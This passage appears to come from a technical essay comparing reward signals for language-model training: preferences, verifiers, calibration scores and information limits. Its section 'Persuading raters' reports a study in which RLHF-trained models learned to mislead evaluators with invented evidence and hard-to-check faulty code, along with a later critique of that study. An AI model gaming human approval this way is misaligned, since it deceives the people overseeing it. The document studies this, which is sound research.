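The same formula covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. A person with access to a robot's off switch chooses between switching it off and letting it continue. A robot that is switched off stands still from that moment, so it can infer that standing still was probably better than its plan. The choice is less obvious with praise and punishment. Studies find that people judge a robot relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat praise as choosing what the robot did and punishment as choosing what the person expected it to do.

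To infer a reward from a person's choice, the developer must know which options the person considered. Suppose 80% of people asked to write an answer give the same one. If they were choosing between that answer and one alternative, its reward is higher than the alternative's by ln 4, or 1.4. If they had 100 alternatives in mind, all as good as one another, its reward is higher than each alternative's by ln 400, or 6.0. In an ordinary comparison, both options are on the screen, but with written answers and corrections the developer has to guess what the options were.

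Developers must also make assumptions about the noise in raters' choices. Only the product of β and r affects those choices, so a careful rater with weak preferences can make the same choices as a careless one with strong preferences. This doesn't matter much with one kind of feedback, because it only changes the scale of the scores. But a developer who combines comparisons with corrections must know how reliable each is relative to the other.

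Jeon and colleagues combine feedback by multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices, which assumes the choices are independent once the reward is fixed. If many raters like confident wording and the intended reward doesn't include it, their errors are not independent, and the method overstates the certainty of the inferred reward.

A common formula helps in deciding which type of feedback to ask for next. In the researchers' tests, demonstrations were most informative when little was known about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later. This is also the usual order in RLHF.

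Stated probabilities can be made to fit. Let the options be every report q from 0 to 1 and let the reward be the negative Brier score. If the person believes the event has probability p, then

P(q) ∝ e^(−β(q − p)²)

The reports form a bell curve around p, cut off at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 at β = 50. But the person's belief now enters through the grounding, which has to specify how likely each outcome is. An observer who knows neither the belief nor how much each outcome matters to the person faces the campaign worker's problem again.

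The formalism also covers handwritten rewards. It treats the designer's choice of reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable mainly in the situations the designer had in mind. On this view, a verifier and a rater's choice are both evidence of one intended reward, but the developer still has to specify a set of options, a grounding and a noise level for each. Jeon and colleagues accept that some feedback won't fit the formalism, and warn that a wrong model of the person could lead to a worse reward than one written by hand.

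### A score for a report and an outcome

The remaining candidate is to write each signal as a score S(report, outcome). Elicitation theory studies which report has the highest expected score for a given distribution of outcomes. A score elicits a property of the distribution, such as its mean, if reporting that property always gives the highest expected score.

For a verifier, the report is an answer and the outcome is the right answer. The score is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so an answer's expected score is its probability of being right. If Ramaphosa has probability 0.6, Zuma 0.2 and other names the rest, the best report is "Ramaphosa", and it would still be the best if his probability were 0.9. The score elicits the most likely answer, or mode, but not its probability.

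When a model states its confidence in an answer, the report is that confidence, q, and the outcome is whether the answer was right. The Brier score elicits p, the probability that the answer is right, as the first section showed. A reward model's report is the probability that a rater will choose A over B, and the log score elicits the share of raters who choose A.

Scoring the same outcomes differently rewards a model for reporting different things. *EmoGavel* (2026), a method for learning preferences in tasks that involve emotion, has a model predict which response is preferred and gives it a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the label. If 60% of raters prefer A, the model does best by always predicting A, so the reward teaches it which response the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is. The method uses the same formula for labels that mark an error the developers planted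 and labels that record an ordinary preference.

| Signal | Report | Outcome | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | an answer | the right answer | the most likely answer |
| Brier score | a probability | whether the answer is right | the probability that it is right |
| Reward model, log score | a probability | a rater's choice | the share of raters who make that choice |
| *EmoGavel*'s preference reward | a choice | a rater's choice | the majority's choice |
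| RLCR | an answer and a probability | the right answer | the most likely answer and its probability |

The last row treats the answer and the confidence as one report. The model chooses its answer but can't influence which answer is right, so the distribution of outcomes is again fixed and the ordinary theory applies. This also explains why the Brier score alone fails, since the best report under it may not include the most likely answer.

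The differences are clearer on a rating scale. Suppose a side effect has severity 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.40, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30. Rewarding an exact match elicits 0, the most likely level. Penalizing the absolute error elicits 2, the median, and penalizing the squared error elicits 1.45, the mean. The log score elicits all four probabilities, which determine the other three answers. The model in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) uses a distribution in this way, reporting the most likely option for a multiple-choice question, the average level for a rating and the probability of "true" for a yes-or-no statement.

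In a sense, then, the full distribution contains the other reports about the same outcome, but not reports about a different outcome. So even a perfect forecast of raters' choices may not show which response is right.

Scores also cannot directly elicit some properties of a single outcome's distribution, such as its variance. If one report is best for two distributions, it is also best for any mixture of them, because its expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of its expected scores under the two. An event that is certain to happen and one that is certain not to both have a variance of 0. A score that elicited variance would make 0 the best report for both, and therefore for an even mixture of them, but that mixture has a variance of ¼. A developer who wants to know how divided raters are has to elicit the share who choose each response and calculate the variance from that.

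Nearly any reward computed from data fits the form S(report, outcome), so two rewards that fit it aren't necessarily alike. Writing rewards in this form is useful because developers have to specify the outcome and the score, since two rewards both called "preference" may elicit different things.

### One optimizer for several signals

Some systems train on all these signals with the same algorithm. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses GRPO for three kinds of data. For problems with known answers, the reward is based on correctness. For preference data, the model scores several responses to a prompt, and its reward is how well the resulting ranking matches the labelled one. For open-ended instructions, the model writes several responses and its own scores for them serve as the reward.

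The ranking reward is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. Four responses make six pairs, so a ranking with one pair reversed gets (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A program can check this easily, but recasting preferences as a checkable ranking problem can change which response wins, because τ and the Bradley–Terry log score can favor different rankings. In the earlier case, 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The ranking A, B, C has the highest average τ, at 0.47, while B, C, A gets 0.20. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same raters put B first.

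Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, against 42.2 for GRPO with a separate reward model. On problems from the AIME maths competition, it scored 16.5% against 12.1%. With Qwen3-8B, the maths averages were nearly equal, at 39.6 for URPO and 39.8 for the separate reward model. Lu and colleagues then left out one kind of data at a time. RewardBench measures how well a model judges other responses. A dash means they gave no figure.

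| Training data | AlpacaEval | Maths average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 44.8 | 35.7 | – |
| No open-ended instructions | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| No problems with known answers | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| No preference data | – | – | 62.4 |

Each kind of data supplied something the others didn't replace. Without preference data, the model was still a poor judge, having improved by only about five points in training. A model trained on preferences and open-ended instructions, with no reasoning problems, scored 84.7 for judging. That is already higher than the 83.6 scored by a reward model trained only on preferences, which is the comparison Lu and colleagues use to credit reasoning problems with improving the model's judgement. The paper's headline judging score of 85.2 comes from the version that did worst on AlpacaEval.

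GRPO, the shared algorithm, compares only responses to the same prompt, and each prompt has one kind of reward. It therefore never has to compare different kinds of reward, such as a Kendall's τ and a verifier's score. The signals affect one another only through the model's parameters, and each signal's share of the data largely determines how much it counts.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend verifiable rewards to creative writing, which has no answer key. They first train a judge to score two texts from 0 to 10. The judge receives a reward of 1 if it gives the higher score to the text that people preferred, and −1 if it gives that text the lower score. Its verdicts then become the reward for training a writer model. For each prompt, the judge compares each of the writer's responses with one drawn at random from the same group. The first stage verifies that the judge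 agrees with a human label, not that the text is good, and the second stage has no human labels to check against.

The reward also discourages the judge from expressing doubt. A correct judgment earns 1 if the gap between the two scores is at least two points, and proportionally less if the gap is smaller, while a mistake always earns −1. Suppose 60% of people prefer text A. Scoring A half a point higher earns 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.25 on average, while scoring it two points higher earns 0.20. Whenever a majority prefers A, however small, the judge maximizes its average reward by scoring A at least two points higher.

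On a test of cultural and creative writing, the judge agreed with people 57.5% of the time, while an ordinary scalar reward model agreed 64.7% of the time. Yet the writing model trained with the judge scored 3.84 on the researchers' own test, against 2.83 for the one trained with the scalar model. The judge-trained model also added about a seventh as much needless praise and explanation of its own work. The scalar-trained model scored higher on the public WritingBench, 8.87 against 8.29, but its responses had begun to turn into gibberish early in training.

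The judge that did better on a fixed test therefore worked less well as a reward, which can happen when a policy learns to exploit a reward model's errors. But the two writers were also trained with different algorithms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. The 3.84 and 2.83 come from another reward model, which the researchers say agrees closely with human ratings. When human evaluators compared two versions that started from a fine-tuned model, they favoured the judge-trained writer on 28 of 166 prompts and the other on 18, with 120 ties. Jia and colleagues leave a single framework for all types of reward to future work.

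Deka's experiments change the optimizer while keeping the signal nearly constant. The models are small text encoders converted to answer biomedical questions, and most of the training methods use the same proper scores. One method is Laya's published recipe, which trains the model using random noise added to the option scores. Its accuracy, corrected for guessing, was 2.5 to 3.0 points below that of ordinary cross-entropy training.

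Most of the deficit came from dividing the reward by its standard deviation. As training reduces the noise, the rewards vary less, so the division magnifies an update that is already erratic. Removing the division and comparing each reward with the average of the others removed most of the deficit. After a standard adjustment that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, no method was clearly better calibrated than cross-entropy. Methods that share a signal can still produce different results, and using the same optimizer doesn't make their signals the same.

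### The case for separate signals

Liu and colleagues argue that verifiable rewards change the statistical problem. Learning from preferences requires estimating a hidden reward from noisy raters who disagree. A verifier has little noise, but the policy may rarely find a correct answer to reinforce. If the policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. More raters would help estimate the hidden reward, and more or better attempts would help the policy find correct answers. Liu and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, since verifiers work only where a program can check the output and usually don't measure qualities such as tone and safety.

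Some developers build this separation into their systems. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles text and images, describes one set of rewards for tasks with known answers and another for open-ended tasks. The second set combines a learned preference model with fixed rules. One rule cuts the reward to zero if a response contains invented references, and another penalizes overconfident claims. Because these tasks have no answer key, the penalty for overconfidence presumably depends on how a response is worded rather than on whether it is right, as a proper score would.

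*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a verifier with a second model that learns to distinguish the policy's responses from ones written by people. The policy is rewarded both for being correct and for being hard to tell apart from a human writer. Neither reward directly trains the policy for the other goal.

Separate signals fit Almeida's view that each branch of post-training has its own target, but training one policy on several of them still requires deciding how much each counts. If a developer adds correctness and human-likeness with equal weight, the policy increases its total reward by losing ten points on one to gain eleven on the other. Neither the answer key nor the human examples provide a reason to prefer equal weights to any others. Reporting the two scores separately at least lets readers see the tradeoff.

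## What each signal says that the others do not

If one signal gives two cases the same result and another gives them different results, no formula can compute the second signal's results from the first's. One such pair rules out that reduction, however closely the two signals agree elsewhere.

### Cases that agree on one signal and differ on another

| Cases | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
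| Two correct proofs, one clear and one hard to follow | Verifier's mark | Raters' choice |
| A polite and a blunt reply, both naming Ramaphosa or both naming Zuma | Raters' choice of the polite reply | Verifier's marks |
| One model is right 50% of the time and states 0.5; another is right 90% of the time and states 0.9 | Calibration error, which is zero | Accuracy |
| Two models are right 60% of the time; one always states 0.6 and the other always states 1 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
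| Two models write the same text but record confidences of 0.7 and 0.99 where raters can't see them | Raters' choice | Calibration score |

A correctness reward treats all correct answers alike, so it gives a policy no reason to prefer the clear proof to the obscure one. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) find that GRPO drifts towards whichever correct answer was already common. Suppose a policy writes the obscure proof 30% of the time, the clear one 10% and a wrong one 60%. In a group of eight samples, the obscure proof appears 2.4 times on average and the clear one 0.8 times, and 43% of groups contain no clear proof. Every correct sample in a group gets the same advantage, so the obscure proof receives three times as much total reinforcement on average, and its lead grows.

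Their remedy adds a penalty for favouring some correct solutions over others. It raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. But a model that gave each of the two proofs equally often would still produce the obscure one half the time, and someone has to read the proofs to know which is clearer.

Conversely, raters' choices between the polite and blunt replies don't reveal whether the replies name the right president. Naming the right president instead of the wrong one raises both replies' scores by the same amount, and under the Bradley–Terry model, raters' choices depend only on the difference between the scores.

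The two calibrated models have different Brier scores, 0.25 and 0.09. But a third model that is right 10% of the time and states a confidence of 0.1 would also score 0.09, so the Brier score can't be used to measure accuracy either.

Raters can't react to a confidence they don't see. Showing it to them introduces the bias described earlier, since reward models give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whether or not raters liked those answers.

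### What unlimited feedback leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited feedback. They treat each kind of feedback as a function of a true reward, so if two rewards would produce the same feedback, no learning method can tell them apart.

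Their theorems cover tasks with many steps. When a language model writes one response to one prompt, the total reward is the score of that response, and the theorems reduce to the following.

| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What remains unknown about the scores |
|---|---|
| The exact score of every response | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry, with a known noise level | One constant added to every score |
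| Choices between lotteries over responses | A constant and a positive scale factor |
| Comparisons without noise | Everything except the order |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the frequency of the less popular choice shows how far apart the scores are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on repeating each pair enough times to measure that frequency. The scores share a single constant only if there are also comparisons across prompts; otherwise, each prompt can have its own.

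Pass/fail marks and comparisons each provide information that the other does not. Suppose a response passes when its score is at least 1. Responses scoring 3 and 2 both pass, and responses scoring 0 and −1 both fail, but 73% of raters choose the better response in each pair, so comparisons alone can't distinguish the two pairs. Conversely, scores of 3 and 2 get the same marks as scores of 3 and 1.5, but the share of raters choosing the better response rises from 73% to 82%. Skalse and colleagues prove that when neither of two sources determines the other, combining them always leaves less unknown than either alone.

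This example assumes that the verifier and the raters respond to one underlying score. If the raters also care about tone, which the verifier doesn't measure, there are two scores to learn, and collecting more of one kind of feedback won't be enough to learn both.

### Where the evidence comes from

Suppose a model answers "Zuma" with a confidence of 0.7 and the verifier marks the answer wrong. The correctness reward is 0. The Brier penalty is 0.49, which we can calculate from the mark and the model's confidence. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that anything computed from a source of feedback cannot resolve ambiguities that the source leaves open. A calibration reward on the model's own answers therefore requires the model to state its confidence, but adds no information about the world beyond the verifier's mark.

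Adding a stated confidence can still make the same correctness label more useful for training. If a model gets a kind of question right 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer. With a correctness reward, all eight samples in such a group score the same, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. A Brier reward still scores a wrong answer at confidence 0.1 above a wrong answer at confidence 0.9, so the model can learn to state low confidence on such questions.

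Raters' choices can reveal that one proof is clearer than another or that one reply is ruder, which no answer key records. Correctness and preference rewards therefore use different evidence. Calibration is a way of reporting on evidence from either source, since a log score can grade forecasts of raters' choices as well as forecasts of whether an answer is correct.

Information theory gives a limit on how much each piece of evidence can carry. If an answer passes with probability p, its mark carries on average

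−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Pass rate | Bits per mark |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

This is also the average log penalty, in base 2, of a forecaster who states p honestly. A mark on a question the model nearly always fails carries little information because the result is nearly always the same.

A choice between two responses also carries at most 1 bit, and 0.72 bits if 80% of raters make the same choice. Converting correctness marks into comparisons loses some information. At a 50% pass rate, the marks for two answers carry 2 bits, while the resulting win, loss or tie carries 1.5. The other half bit is lost because a tie doesn't distinguish two right answers from two wrong ones.

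These figures measure how unpredictable the feedback is, but some of that unpredictability has nothing to do with the responses. When raters choose at random between two equally good responses, their choice carries 1 bit but reveals nothing about either response. If each response is equally likely to be the better one and raters pick the worse one 20% of the time, each choice carries 1 bit in total but only 0.28 bits about which response is better.

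### Training on correctness and measuring confidence

Experiments can show whether ignoring a signal does damage in practice. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the right label. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two tasks, answering common-sense questions and flagging unsafe prompts. Each task had 500 training examples and two test datasets, one familiar and one new.

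The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the token that stated its decision. The table averages the paper's results over the three models and four test sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 18.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 6.3 points |
| RLVR with GRPO | 86.0% | 13.3 points |
| GRPO with a calibration loss | 86.3% | 8.5 points |

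RLVR produced more accurate models than supervised fine-tuning, but they were less well calibrated. Even so, their calibration error was lower than the untrained model's in all twelve comparisons. A model that is right 86% of the time and always certain would have a calibration error of 14 points, so the RLVR models must have remained nearly certain of almost everything. Their calibration error fell because they made fewer mistakes, as Yaldiz and colleagues also conclude.

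To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 answers per question from the untrained models. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of them, so RLVR had almost no cautious answers to reinforce. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to the opposite decision. The model switched its decision at least 92% of the time, again with near certainty. The token's probability apparently reflects how clearly the written reasoning points to a conclusion, not how likely that conclusion is to be true.

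The supervised models gave their decisions without writing any reasoning, so the difference in calibration could come partly from that and not only from the reward. The two methods also get different evidence. With five equally likely options, the right label carries 2.3 bits of information, while a pass/fail mark on a random guess carries 0.72.

The calibration loss in the last row of the table acts only on the decision token. It pulls that token's probability towards 1 when the decision is right, and pulls the options towards equal probabilities when it is wrong. This needs no evidence beyond the verifier's mark. The loss reduces overconfidence but does not remove the incentive for it. With two options, a decision that is right 70% of the time has an average target of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is higher than the calibrated probability of 0.7.

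### Training on preferences and measuring confidence

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) added preference training to the comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, then averaged the results over seven tasks. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

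| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both methods lowered the average calibration error. The only measure that got worse on average was how well the DPO-trained model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school maths, that measure fell from 77% to 63%, even though accuracy rose. Since the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show how much damage that earlier training did.

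Xie and colleagues show how poor calibration limits a program that acts on a model's confidence. Their system looked up documents for a trivia question only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which it searched only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were near 0 or 1. With the supervised model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so developers could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

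In *CATTO*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding DPO to a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B. They posed five datasets as multiple-choice questions and used DeepSeek-R1 to generate the reasoning for the training examples. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, DPO raised calibration error by only 0.02 to 1.55 points on four datasets and lowered it on the fifth. The largest rise came when they trained on MMLU and tested on a different dataset, ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. Calibration error on ANLI rose from 17.4 to 23.3 points, while accuracy rose from 30.8% to 37.1%.

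DPO did more harm when the researchers used confidence to choose between answers. On SNLI, another test of whether one statement follows from another, DPO raised single-answer accuracy from 72.4% to 75.4%. But when the researchers sampled eight answers and kept the one with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 72.5% before DPO to 68.5% after it, so confidence had become a worse guide for choosing among answers.

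The paper's remedy, also called CATTO, adds a loss that compares the probability of the model's most probable token with an estimate of whether that token is correct. The estimate uses the reference answer, which a preference pair alone doesn't contain. On the five datasets, the added loss lowered calibration error by 2.2 to 7.6 points compared with DPO alone, and choosing among eight answers on SNLI reached 82.8% accuracy.

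The loss has weaker support in theory than in these results. Parikh and colleagues use the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, the linear score, which rewards exaggeration if the loss treats the estimate of correctness as fixed. The improvement presumably comes from lowering confidence where the model's most probable token is wrong, rather than from an incentive to state true probabilities.

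### Persuading raters

A policy can also raise its preference reward by making wrong answers more convincing. In the best-known test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers, so they could compare people's approval with actual correctness.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each output. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

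The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on judgments of answers to that task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how their evaluators checked code.

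| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as a case study, reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the setting where approval rose by 9.4. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The models' faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed evaluators' tests.

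Rewarding approval had raised approval but done little for correctness. When they rewarded only correctness instead, correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. In the reading task, the reward depended on the chosen answer and not on the argument for it, and the unconvincing arguments left evaluators unsure.

The evaluators' confidence ratings are weak evidence about calibration, because the payments in the programming task encouraged them to exaggerate. An evaluator who was 60% sure of a verdict would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75% and $2 by saying "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose the payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the ratings as probabilities.

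The main results of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, which may explain much of the effect. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

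One failed rerun doesn't settle whether the results hold in the other settings, but the figures in the table are no longer good evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters. The reverse experiment is also weak evidence, since it came from the same study. The conflict between the rewards doesn't depend on either result. If a rater approves a convincing wrong answer and a verifier rejects it, the two rewards favour different policies whether or not a particular training run produces that answer.

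### Could one preference contain all three signals?

One reply is that these failures come from asking raters the wrong question. Raters could instead compare responses on overall quality, including correctness, clarity and the honesty of the stated confidence, but they would need the relevant evidence to do so.

Evaluators' verdicts can be weak evidence of correctness. In the reading task, evaluators misjudged 41% to 43% of outputs even before the disputed training. If half the outputs were right and both kinds of mistake were equally common, a verdict with a 43% error rate would carry about 0.015 bits of information about correctness, compared with one bit for a perfect verifier's mark. Raters with more time or the answer key would do better, but giving them the key means adding the verifier's evidence to theirs.

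LACIE, a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, builds preference pairs from both whether an answer is correct and whether a listener accepts it. A response does well if the listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, and badly otherwise. Training on these pairs therefore encourages the model to sound sure when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. DPO can use the pairs like any others, but making them requires both an answer key and a listener.

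Even these pairs don't necessarily reward honest probabilities. If listeners' thresholds for accepting an answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model states its confidence as q, then a share q of listeners accepts the answer. The share who decide correctly is again the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. Honesty becomes optimal if each mistake is weighted according to the listener's threshold, as in the bets that add up to the Brier score. To reward honesty, the pairs would therefore have to reflect both which listeners made mistakes and how much each mistake mattered to them.

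Even if a rater sees both the confidence and the mark, no number of noiseless comparisons between single answers can show whether the rater has the Brier, log or linear score in mind. For a single answer, all three scores depend only on the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, and they get worse as that distance grows. They therefore rank any two marked answers the same way. Under all three, a right answer at 0.9 and a wrong answer at 0.3 both beat a right answer at 0.6. Yet only the Brier and log scores make honesty optimal.

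Raters could reveal the difference by comparing whole records. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, but one always states a confidence of 0.7 and the other always states 1. The honest model has a lower average penalty than the exaggerating one under the Brier score (0.21 against 0.30), but a higher one under the linear score (0.42 against 0.30). Such comparisons are choices between lotteries, which in the analysis by Skalse and colleagues determine the scores up to a constant and a scale factor.

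A rater would need roughly 100 marked answers at a stated confidence of 0.7 to notice reliably that a model is right only 60% of the time. In a sample of that size, the share of right answers has a standard error of about 5 points, half the gap. A developer who has those marks can calculate the Brier score directly and ask raters about clarity and tone instead.
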